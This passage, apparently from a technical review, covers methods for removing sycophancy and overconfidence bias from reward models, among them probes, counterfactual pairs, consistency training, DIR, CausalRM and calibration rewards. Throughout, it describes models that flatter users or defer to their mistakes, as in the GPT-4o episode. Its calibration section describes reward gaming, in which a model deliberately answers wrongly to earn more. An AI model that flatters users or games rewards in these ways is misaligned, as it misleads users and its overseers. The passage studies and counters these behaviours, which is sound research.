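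Fein and colleagues checked whether the reward models represent the two kinds of agreement differently. They trained linear classifiers on the models' internal features and scored them by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| What the classifier had to tell apart | AUC across the five reward models | AUC after removing one direction |
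|---|---|---|
| Long and short answers | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Hedged and direct answers | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Agreement with a wrong and with a right suggestion | 0.49 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.53 |

Hedging lies largely along one direction in the reward models' activations, so removing that direction works. Agreement with a wrong suggestion looks much like agreement with a right one, which leaves no clear direction to remove with a linear probe. Shapira and colleagues' penalty depends on this distinction because it applies only when the user is mistaken. A detector of agreement alone does not show whether the user is mistaken, and these reward models do not seem to hold that information in a form that a linear probe can read reliably.

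This does not contradict Papadatos and Freedman. A poem has no correct review, so they could count any influence of the user's opinion as sycophancy, and they did not measure what a chatbot loses by ignoring the user. They also set the size of their penalty by hand, whereas a full projection removes only what lies along the direction. Their result supports probe penalties for tasks where the user's view should not affect the response, but on factual questions it sometimes should.

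No one appears to have tried either method on apparent effort. The training pairs would be easy to write, but a probe built from one sign of effort might not detect the others.

### Sycophancy scores at OpenAI

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. The update made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, and the next day it began withdrawing the update.

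According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The covariance condition shows how that could happen. If the total reward is a weighted sum of signals, its covariance with agreement is the same weighted sum:

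$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big(A,\sum_k w_k r_k\Big)=\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,r_k)$$

Suppose the primary signal has a covariance of −0.02 with agreement and user ratings have a covariance of +0.03. Weak optimisation reduces agreement if all the weight is on the primary signal, but increases it if each signal has half the weight, because the combined covariance is then +0.005. This happens even though the primary signal has not changed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, including the use of memory and newer data, so the explanation is plausible but not established by an experiment.

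OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. A detector would have been useful as a test before release, even without a penalty in training.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI promised to change its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI scored how sycophantic the model's responses were in conversations representative of real use, and used the score as a reward signal in training. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, quotes the description of this method from the system card, the document in which OpenAI describes its testing. OpenAI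 also claims in the card to have made significant advances in minimising sycophancy.

OpenAI used a sycophancy score to train GPT-5, so a major developer considered the score good enough to train on. Its use is weaker evidence that the score captured all of sycophancy, because a score used in training can improve while the agreement it misses grows, as in the worked example. A measure not used in training, such as Gaebler and colleagues' framing gap, would be a more convincing check.

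## The case for removing a bias without scoring it

When a developer uses a sycophancy score as a reward, the chatbot can learn to exploit the score's errors. Some researchers try to avoid this by correcting the reward model before using it to train the chatbot. They give the reward model examples in which a trait should make no difference to the score, or they limit the information the model can use when scoring. They then don't have to measure the trait in each answer the chatbot writes.

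These methods have worked well when the trait was a stock phrase such as "Yes, you are right." There is much less evidence that they work for agreement itself, and most still need someone to name the trait or label examples of it.

### Rewriting an answer to change one trait

A counterfactual pair is two responses that differ in one trait and are otherwise as alike as possible. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to create such pairs for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. The model took an ordinary answer and exaggerated one trait. In the paper's example, the sycophantic version of an answer about exercise opens by praising the user for asking.

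A language model rewriting an answer also makes changes that nobody asked for. Suppose the original answer has a reward of 1.0, and the language model adds flattery worth 0.2 but also fixes clumsy wording, which is worth 0.3. The rewritten answer scores 1.5, so flattery seems to be worth 0.5. To correct for this, Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE, a procedure Reber and colleagues proposed in 2024. The language model then rewrites the flattering answer to remove the flattery, and the researchers compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite keeps the better wording and scores 1.3, so the difference is 0.2, the true value of the flattery.

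The errors cancel only if the second pass adds no new ones. If each pass also adds padding that raises the score by 0.1, the two versions score 1.6 and 1.5, and flattery seems to add only 0.1.

Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per trait. In the sycophancy pairs, the user's question expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy. Three language-model judges preferred the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Four reward models preferred it about as often as people did, but still disagreed with them on a substantial share of the pairs. Two judges can have the same average preference and still disagree often. If a reward model and a group of people each prefer the sycophantic answer in half of the pairs, independently of each other, they will disagree on about half of them.

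To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues continued the reward models' training with added pairs in which the exaggerated version $y'$ always loses to the plain version $y$:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)$$

Averaged over the five traits, reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often reward models and people favoured the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0, and the models maintained their overall accuracy on RewardBench, a general test. These averages don't show the effect on sycophancy alone.

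A developer could instead label the added pairs as ties, which trains the reward model to give the two versions equal scores. Suppose the original data contain pairs that differ only in flattery, and raters chose the flattering answer in 60% of them. The developer then adds more pairs of the same kind. The table shows how the label on the added pairs affects the flattering answer's lead in reward.

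| Added pairs as a share of all such pairs | Flattering answer always loses | Every added pair is a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 17% | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 50% | −0.85 | 0.20 |
| 80% | −1.99 | 0.08 |

If the flattering answer loses in every added pair, the number of pairs acts like the weight $\lambda$ in a length penalty, and too many pairs reverse the bias. Labelling the pairs as ties never reverses the bias, but it doesn't remove it completely either. Bharadwaj and colleagues judge a reward model by whether it favours the exaggerated version as often as people do. For sycophancy, people favoured that version about half the time, which is closer to a tie than to a loss.

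### Changing quality and leaving the bias unnamed

A developer can request pairs only for the biases they have thought of. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to remove this limit with a method called Crome. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factuality and relevance, and then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

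These pairs alone would not remove a length bias, because a clearer answer may also be a longer one. Crome therefore reuses the same pairs with an unrelated question and labels them as ties. If the better version leads by $u$ for its quality and $\ell$ for its length, the two kinds of pair require

$$u+\ell>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0+\ell=0$$

Neither answer helps with the unrelated question, so quality drops out of the second condition. The reward model must then set $\ell$ to zero and base its preference on $u$, even though no one specified length as a bias. Crome also keeps only the added pairs that a baseline reward model gets wrong or predicts with low confidence. Average accuracy on RewardBench improved by up to 5.4%, with larger gains on the safety and reasoning questions.

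RRM, a robust training method that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, also shuffles responses across prompts. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes RRM's aim as eliminating "context-free artifacts", meaning features of an answer that don't depend on the prompt.

Length is such a feature, but agreement is not. Suppose a user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and one answer endorses this. If a developer moves the answer to a question about baking bread, it is as long as before but no longer agrees with anyone. With $a$ as the unearned reward for agreement, the two conditions become

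$$u+a>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0+0=0$$

The second condition holds for any value of $a$, so the tie does not reduce $a$. But if the answer also contains "You're right", that phrase is still there after the move, so the tie teaches the reward model to ignore it. Shuffling should therefore remove a preference for the wording of agreement but not for agreement itself. This is an inference from how the pairs work, not an experimental result.

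Crome's factuality pairs could still help reduce a bias toward agreement. If the user says Australia's capital is Sydney and the original answer says Canberra, a less factual rewrite may well say Sydney, and the pair then trains the reward model to prefer the answer that disagrees. When the user is right, the same procedure produces a pair in which the better answer agrees. If users in the data are right 80% of the time, the better answer agrees with the user in about 80% of these pairs, so the reward model could learn to reward agreement instead of factuality. A developer could prevent this by using as many prompts where the user is wrong as prompts where the user is right.

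### Changing the user's opinion

Rewriting an answer can add or remove flattery, but it can't easily change whether a factual answer agrees with the user while keeping it correct, so changing agreement requires editing the prompt. Consistency training, which had been applied to sycophancy by 2025, trains the chatbot to respond the same way whether or not the prompt includes the user's opinion.

The developer starts with a plain question $x$ and makes a second version $x^{+}$ that adds an opinion, such as "I think the answer is Sydney". The chatbot answers the plain question, and then trains to give the same answer to the version with the opinion:

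$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x^{+})\big]$$

The method trains on the chatbot's own answers, so it needs no raters and no detector of agreement. Another version matches the chatbot's internal activations on the text the two prompts share.

The same idea would suit a reward model. Let $\Delta(x)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$ be the lead of a correct answer over a wrong one. The developer could add the loss

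$$\big(\Delta(x^{+})-\Delta(x)\big)^2$$

If an answer gets an undeserved bonus $b$ for agreeing with the user, the user's opinion raises or lowers one answer's lead over the other by $b$. The loss is $b^2$ in both cases, so it is zero only when $b$ is zero, no matter how often the users in the data are right.

The drawback, as with Fein and colleagues' agreement probe, is the loss of useful evidence from users. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the chatbot's own choice is right 60% of the time. A user who is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's, disagrees with it. The probability that the chatbot is right is then

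$$\frac{0.6\times0.2}{0.6\times0.2+0.4\times0.8}\approx27\%$$

When a user's opinion carries information, the chatbot should change its answer, but consistency training teaches it not to. A developer could limit this harm by training only on prompts where the opinion carries no information, such as when a user says they like their own poem.

An experiment by Gaebler and colleagues with such prompts indirectly supports this approach. They trained chatbots on answers that stayed close to one written without the user's opinion in the prompt, and the chatbots' ratings came to depend less on that opinion. However, they used a grader to compare the answers, while consistency training needs only the edited prompts.

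Someone still has to find the opinion before adding or removing it. This is easy when a user writes "I think the answer is Sydney", but harder when a user asks "Isn't modern art just lazy?", because removing the opinion means writing a different question.

### Limiting what the reward model can encode

In DIR, Li and colleagues train a reward model against a small classifier. The method can use any label that compares the two answers in a pair, such as which one is more sycophantic.

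For the main experiment, they took HelpSteer3, a public set of human preferences, and inserted "Yes, you are right." at the start of some responses. They varied the share of the training data that contained the phrase and how often it appeared in the response that raters had chosen. For testing, they added the phrase only to rejected responses. The table shows accuracy on clean pairs and on pairs with the phrase. InfoRM again relies on compression alone.

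| Share of data with the phrase | How often it was in the chosen response | Ordinary reward model | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 85.2% → 83.1% | 86.0% → 86.6% | 87.5% → 85.1% |
| 40% | 70% | 84.4% → 82.6% | 86.3% → 87.2% | 87.4% → 88.6% |
| 80% | 70% | 86.4% → 79.7% | 86.4% → 84.0% | 87.2% → 86.2% |
| 40% | 30% | 86.0% → 88.9% | 88.1% → 90.3% | 87.4% → 93.9% |
| 80% | 30% | 82.3% → 90.7% | 89.5% → 91.9% | 88.0% → 92.2% |

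DIR helped most in the third row, where an ordinary reward model lost 6.7 points because of the phrase and DIR lost only 1.0. Without a label, InfoRM achieved about two-thirds of DIR's improvement on the pairs with the phrase.

The last two rows, where the phrase had mostly marked the worse response during training, suggest that the phrase still affected the reward model's scores after DIR. If it had no effect, accuracy would be about the same with and without it, but DIR's accuracy rose by 6.5 and 4.2 points when the phrase appeared. Some of this may be noise. DIR seems to have made the phrase less likely to cause errors without removing its effect on the scores.

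Li and colleagues also corrected length and sycophancy together, using a separate classifier for each. When the phrase appeared in 40% of the data, mostly in chosen responses, accuracy on the pairs containing it was 82.6% without correction, 88.6% with the sycophancy correction alone and 84.4% with both corrections. The length correction was also slightly weaker in combination. The correlation between length and reward was 0.48 without correction, 0.42 with the length correction alone and 0.44 with both. Even so, the reward model with both corrections had the best overall accuracy on RM-Bench, at 70.0% compared with 67.3% for the uncorrected model.

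### When independence is too strict

The experimenters knew where the phrase was because they had inserted it. To use DIR on real agreement, a developer would need a detector or raters to label every training pair, but wouldn't need labels for the answers the chatbot writes later.

Random mistakes in those labels do less harm here than in a regression adjustment. Suppose a pair's two possible labels are equally common, and each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the reward model's chances of preferring the first answer when that answer is the more agreeable one and when it is not. With the mistaken labels, the measured difference is

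$$(1-2\varepsilon)(p_1-p_0)$$

The measured difference is zero only if the true difference is zero, so imperfect labels can in principle still remove the whole bias. In practice they weaken the correction. When the difference is small, the mutual information shrinks by roughly the square of $1-2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of labels that are wrong. With 20% of labels wrong, the developer would need a weight about 2.8 times as large to compensate. Systematic mistakes are more serious, because if the labels always miss soft agreement, the loss does not discourage the reward model from favouring it.

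Removing agreement bias can also reduce accuracy when the labels are perfect, because agreement is often a sign of a correct answer. Suppose every prompt has one correct and one wrong answer, and users back the correct one 80% of the time. A perfect reward model then prefers the agreeing answer on 80% of prompts. To make its preferences independent of agreement, it would have to prefer that answer only half the time, and its accuracy could then be at most 70%. If users were right half the time, a perfect reward model would already be independent of agreement and would lose no accuracy. DIR therefore needs training data in which agreement and correctness are unrelated, which a developer can arrange for factual questions but not easily for advice.

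### Methods that need no label

Yang and colleagues' method, CausalRM, does without labels for the trait. It compresses the reward model's features for an answer into two smaller vectors, $\mathbf z_C$ for what should determine the reward and $\mathbf z_N$ for everything else, and calculates the reward from $\mathbf z_C$ alone. The training objective, with some terms combined, is

$$\min_{\text{reward model}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\;\;\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+a_1\mathcal L_{\text{compress}}+a_2\mathcal L_{\text{rebuild}}-a_3\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$$

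The first loss fits the reward model to the raters' choices. The compression loss limits how much information the two vectors hold, and the rebuilding loss requires the two together to hold enough to recover the original features. The adversary is a small model trained to predict the raters' choices from $\mathbf z_N$. The reward model is trained to make those predictions fail, which pushes information that predicts the choices out of $\mathbf z_N$.

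For the sycophancy test, Yang and colleagues inserted "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones in Anthropic's dialogue data. In the test data, the phrase appeared before 30% of each. For comparison, the table includes the accuracy of the same kind of reward model trained on unaltered data, where Yang and colleagues report it.

| Reward model | Same kind of dialogue | Other datasets |
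|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% (−11.4 points) | 53.9% (−5.8) |
| InfoRM | 66.8% (−4.0) | 57.3% (−2.5) |
| ODIN, told about the phrase | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.6% (−1.7) | 61.2% (−1.1) |

CausalRM did better than a version of ODIN that targeted the phrase directly. It also became more sensitive to correctness in mathematics, so the improvement evidently did not come from a general loss of sensitivity. When the researchers changed a correct final answer to a wrong one but kept the working the same, CausalRM lowered the reward in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for an ordinary reward model.

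It is less clear why the method works. Nothing in the loss identifies agreement, or a stock phrase, as a bias. A trait that raters favour helps to predict their choices, so the first loss draws it into $\mathbf z_C$ and the adversary drives it out of $\mathbf z_N$. If the insertions were independent, the phrase appeared in only the chosen response in 64% of the training pairs, and in only the rejected one in 4%. Surprisingly, CausalRM mostly did not use this strong clue. Compression seems to be important, because removing it from both vectors reduced accuracy to 46.0%.

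Yang and colleagues also prove that $\mathbf z_C$ can recover the true determinants of the reward, but the proof relies on assumptions that the training objective does not enforce. It requires several settings in which irrelevant traits vary while the rule for the reward stays the same, and $\mathbf z_C$ must have the same distribution in all of them. It also assumes that irrelevant traits have no effect on the reward once the relevant ones are known. This last assumption fails if raters favor responses that agree with them.

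*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) states more directly what it takes to separate bias from quality. Its first theorem uses a surrogate, an observable label for the unwanted trait, such as an answer's length. All the underlying features that are independent of the surrogate can be recovered, provided the surrogate has a rich enough effect on the others. In practice, the method trains a model to compress and rebuild the text, penalizes any dependence between the surrogate and the features meant to be independent of it, $\mathbf z_C$, and then fits the reward to $\mathbf z_C$. When users are usually right, the method has the same problem as DIR, because correctness then depends on agreement and is treated as part of the bias.

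Their second theorem uses differences between raters instead of the surrogate. Suppose one rater cares about accuracy and length, and another about accuracy and agreement. Accuracy is the only feature they share, so keeping only the shared features removes both biases without anyone having to identify them. The theorem assumes that every rater responds to all the features that matter, that no bias is shared by all raters, and that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of features.

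Ng and colleagues point out that a bias shared by every rater would be indistinguishable from a real part of quality. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment showed that raters differ in how much they favor agreement. Combining ratings from groups that differ in this way might therefore help, but only if some raters have no preference for agreement, since even a weak preference counts as shared.

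The experiments used the version with a surrogate. Ng and colleagues took questions in which the user proposes an answer and inserted "Yes, you are right." so that it usually accompanied the preferred response. They made the phrase a less reliable clue in the test data. Their method's worst accuracy across the tests was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. The models were small and old, which may be why even the best result was not much above chance.

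### What a stock phrase can test

A program can search for "Yes, you are right." or "Sure, here is the response:" as exactly as it can count tokens. These experiments therefore test whether a method can remove something already easy to measure. They are useful tests for methods such as CausalRM, which don't use the count, but the phrases are poor substitutes for agreement.

Yang and colleagues' phrase expresses willingness to answer, not a view on anything the user believes. Li and colleagues added their phrase to responses at set rates, whether or not the response agreed with the user. Ng and colleagues came closer to testing agreement, because their prompts contained an opinion and the phrase appeared in answers that endorsed that opinion. But they still varied the phrase, so a reward model could pass the test by ignoring those four words.

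Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 for endorsing the user's stance and another 0.3 for saying "you are right". A method that removes the second bonus completely would do well in all these tests, but an answer that endorses the user without the phrase would still gain 0.5. In the earlier example with $\beta=2$, that gain raised agreement with mistaken users from 30% to 54%.

A better test would keep both answers fixed and change only the user's claim, which requires neither a stock phrase nor a judge. In a similar test, Fein and colleagues' probe left most of the caving to the user in place, and a method that succeeds with a stock phrase could do the same.

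### Confidence and apparent effort

Counterfactual pairs are better suited to expressed confidence, because adding a hedge doesn't change the answer's factual claim. If a developer labels hedged and direct versions as ties, hedging should lose its effect on the reward, but that is also the most a flat penalty can do. When the correct answers are known, the developer can go further by marking the direct version as better when the answer is correct and the hedged version as better when it is wrong. This teaches the reward model the ranking that Fein and colleagues recommend, and the developer needs to know the truth only for the training pairs. The reward model would still have to recognise which new answers are likely to be wrong.

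Some signs of effort are just as easy to edit. A rewriter can delete a claim to have checked every figure twice, and labelling the two versions a tie then trains the reward model to ignore the claim. Extra steps are harder to edit out because they may help the reader or make a mistake easier to find. Removing them may therefore change quality as well as apparent effort, so someone has to decide whether the shorter version is equally good before labelling the pair a tie.

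## The case for changing the feedback

A developer can change the feedback so that a trait earns no reward, instead of correcting a reward that already favours it. This means changing what raters or programs judge, or who judges. For example, claiming certainty earns a chatbot nothing extra if its reward depends on whether the answer was right and how well its stated confidence matched its chance of being right. Experiments show large gains from this kind of training on questions with known answers. The case for changing the feedback on agreement and apparent effort rests more on argument than on experiment.

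### Why an honest probability earns the most

Suppose a chatbot answers a question and states a probability $q$ that the answer is correct. Let $a$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared gap between $q$ and $a$. To use it as a reward, a developer adds a minus sign:

$$S(q,a)=-(q-a)^2$$

If the answer's true chance of being correct is $p$, the expected reward is

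$$-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)$$

The chatbot's choice of $q$ affects only the first term, which is negative unless $q=p$. The chatbot therefore does best by reporting its true chance. With $p=0.6$:

| Reported probability | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.28 |
| 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

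Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score. Many natural rules are not proper. If the reward were $-|q-a|$, without the square, reporting 1.0 would score −0.40 on average and reporting the honest 0.6 would score −0.48, so the chatbot would score best by claiming certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong. The logarithmic score, which gives $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, is proper, but it has no lower limit.

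A program reads the chatbot's stated confidence and checks the answer, so the developer doesn't need to know $p$ or measure how certain the answer sounds. Over many questions, the chatbot gets the most reward if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Such a chatbot is calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are correct.

### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

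Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to the usual reward for a correct answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

$$R(q,a)=a-(q-a)^2$$

The expected reward is $p^2-(q-p)^2$. Honest reporting makes the second term zero and leaves $p^2$, which grows with the chance of being right. The chatbot therefore has a reason both to find the best answer it can and to report its confidence honestly.

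They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs in two-thirds of the examples, so low confidence was often justified. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. The last two columns show averages over six datasets that the model was not trained on.

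| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained on correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Trained on correctness, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training on correctness alone made calibration worse on new datasets, probably because it rewards confident and hesitant guesses equally. RLCR cut calibration error on those datasets by more than half and lost little accuracy on HotpotQA. It was only slightly better calibrated than the separate classifier, but the classifier requires running a second large model. On mathematics, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, matching the classifier.

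The RLCR model also wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number. To test whether the analysis or the reward mattered more, Damani and colleagues removed the analysis from RLCR and added it to the model trained on correctness. On HotpotQA, the error was 0.09 for RLCR without the analysis and 0.34 for the correctness-trained model with it, so most of the gain came from the reward.

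### When a wrong answer earns more

Combining the two rewards badly can teach a chatbot to give wrong answers on purpose. Under the Brier score alone, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, scores −0.24 on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, scores higher, at 0.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which rewards avoid this. Let a right answer with stated confidence $c$ earn $f(c)$ and a wrong one earn $g(c)$. An honest chatbot with a chance $p$ of being right then expects

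$$V(p)=p\,f(p)+(1-p)\,g(p)$$

If the rule is proper, a tiny change in stated confidence around $p$ makes no difference to the expected reward, so the slope of $V$ is just

$$V'(p)=f(p)-g(p)$$

A better chance of being right therefore never lowers the expected reward, provided that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one given with the same confidence. Since $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls, a developer only needs to check this condition near zero confidence. RLCR meets it because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. If the developer doubles the weight on the Brier score, a right answer with zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one still earns 0. A chatbot that has a 30% chance of answering correctly, and honestly reports 30% confidence, then earns −0.12 on average. It does better by writing "Unknown" with zero confidence, which earns 0.

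Tan and colleagues found this behaviour in training. The table shows the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
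| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled weight, the model lost a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if it gave up on the questions it was least likely to get right. The damage from this reward varied widely between datasets, from almost no loss of accuracy on one set of mathematics problems to nearly zero accuracy on another. Passing the theoretical test doesn't guarantee good training either. One reward that passed it still lowered accuracy on the easy problems in the second mathematics set from 53% to 33%.

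The RLCR reward is also equivalent to a familiar kind of quiz. In a framework by Kalai and colleagues that Tan and colleagues build on, a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. With $t=0.75$, for instance, a wrong answer costs 3. A stated confidence of $c$ can then mean that the chatbot would answer in every quiz with $t$ below $c$. If we average the payoffs over all values of $t$ with weights $2(1-t)$, a right answer earns

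$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-c)^2$$

and a wrong one earns

$$-\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=-c^2$$

These are the RLCR rewards. Other weights give other proper scoring rules, some of which penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence. In most of Tan and colleagues' experiments, the models tended to err in the direction that the chosen rule penalised less.

A later proposal, *RL-ARC* (2026), also combines correctness with the Brier score, but has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

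### Scoring the confidence separately

A developer can also prevent deliberate failure by training only the stated confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model write an answer, which then stays fixed, and state its confidence from 0 to 10 in a second step. Only the second step earns a reward, based on the logarithmic score. The reward doesn't train the answers, so the model can't raise it by answering badly. The probabilities stop just short of 0 and 1, which keeps the penalty for a confident mistake finite.

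They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A probe trained on the model's activations did about as well on TriviaQA, with an error of 0.019, but transferred less well:

| Calibration error after training on TriviaQA | Original model | Probe | Rewarding Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
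| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 0.448 | 0.210 | 0.115 |
| Everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA) | 0.282 | 0.482 | 0.293 |

On CommonsenseQA, the trained model was no better calibrated than the original, but it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The AUC of its stated confidence rose from 0.54 to 0.64. Its confidence scores were therefore more useful for ranking answers but remained inaccurate as probabilities.

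### Earlier methods without an answer key

Both methods need to know which answers are right. An earlier approach used the reward model's scores instead. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) first showed that reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence. They added a stated confidence of 7–10 to one copy of each answer and 0–3 to another. The reward models they tested consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when raters had rejected the answer.

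Their first correction, PPO-M, continues the reward model's training on such copies. If $h$ is a high score and $\ell$ a low one, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y^{+},h)-r(y^{+},\ell)\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(y^{-},\ell)-r(y^{-},h)\big)$$

The reward model learns to prefer high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers that they rejected. The second correction, PPO-C, hides the stated confidence from the reward model. It removes the confidence score $s$ from the response, obtains a reward $\hat r$ for the rest and compares it with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards:

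$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Suppose $\bar r=1$. An answer with $\hat r=1.5$ earns 1.9 if the chatbot states 90% confidence and 1.1 if it states 10%. An answer with $\hat r=0.5$ earns 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%.

The formula rewards confidence in answers that the reward model scores highly, but it isn't a proper scoring rule. The reward is linear in $s$, so the confidence that maximizes it is always 0% or 100%, even for an answer that scores barely above average.

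On CommonsenseQA, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a calibration error of 0.173 after training with ordinary PPO, 0.121 with PPO-M and 0.046 with PPO-C. Both variants scored close to ordinary PPO on two benchmarks of open-ended requests. Results on other datasets were weaker. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared the methods on TriviaQA, PPO-M had an error of 0.326 and PPO-C 0.361, about as bad as the untrained model's 0.346.

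The larger concern is that a preferred answer may be wrong. If the raters favour agreement or the reward model scores it higher, both methods would train the chatbot to state more confidence when it agrees with the user, which would link two biases that a developer wants to remove.

### Rewards that don't depend on the user's opinion

For agreement, the simplest change is to reward answers that have been checked and found correct. If a program compares the answer with an answer key, agreeing with the user earns a reward only when the user is right. Shapira and colleagues argue that if such a reward still favoured agreement, the checking program would be at fault, since no rater's preferences are involved.

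Training with a correct checker can still make a chatbot defer to users. Suppose the chatbot would be right 60% of the time on its own, and users in the training data are right 80% of the time. Copying the user then gets an average reward of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for ignoring the user. Copying works well with these users but would be harmful with users who are usually wrong. A developer could attach suggestions at random, but then the chatbot would ignore useful suggestions too, which is also a drawback of consistency training. The experiments with RLCR and its successors don't show how serious this problem is, because they measured accuracy and calibration on questions without a user's opinion.

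Blinded grading is another possibility. The chatbot sees the full prompt $x^{+}$, including the user's opinion, but the rater or reward model sees a version $x$ without it and scores

$$r(x,y)\quad\text{with}\quad y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x^{+})$$

A grader who doesn't know the user's opinion can't reward an answer for matching it. Unlike consistency training, blinded grading leaves the chatbot free to use what the user says. If the user correctly points out that the capital of Australia is Canberra, the chatbot can change its answer and get a higher score from a grader who knows the fact. Blinding helps only if the grader can recognise a good answer without the user's help.

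However, the answer can still reveal the user's opinion, as in "You're right that it's Sydney", so someone would have to edit such phrases out before grading. When the user asks for advice, their opinion may be part of the question. A grader can't judge a reply to someone who wants to leave their job without knowing that they want to leave.

Indirect evidence supports the idea. PPO-C applies the same principle to stated confidence by hiding it from the reward model. Gaebler and colleagues reduced sycophancy with a baseline that left out the user's opinion, but their grader compared answers instead of scoring them blind.

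### Raters who did not write the prompt

A developer can also change the raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, as visitors to Chatbot Arena do. A user who holds a misconception may prefer an answer that repeats it because they believe it is true, while an independent rater may not share the misconception.

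Suppose people who hold a certain misconception prefer the answer that repeats it 80% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 20% of the time. If the authors of such prompts rate the answers, the agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons. If 30% of independent raters share the misconception, it wins

$$0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2=38\%$$

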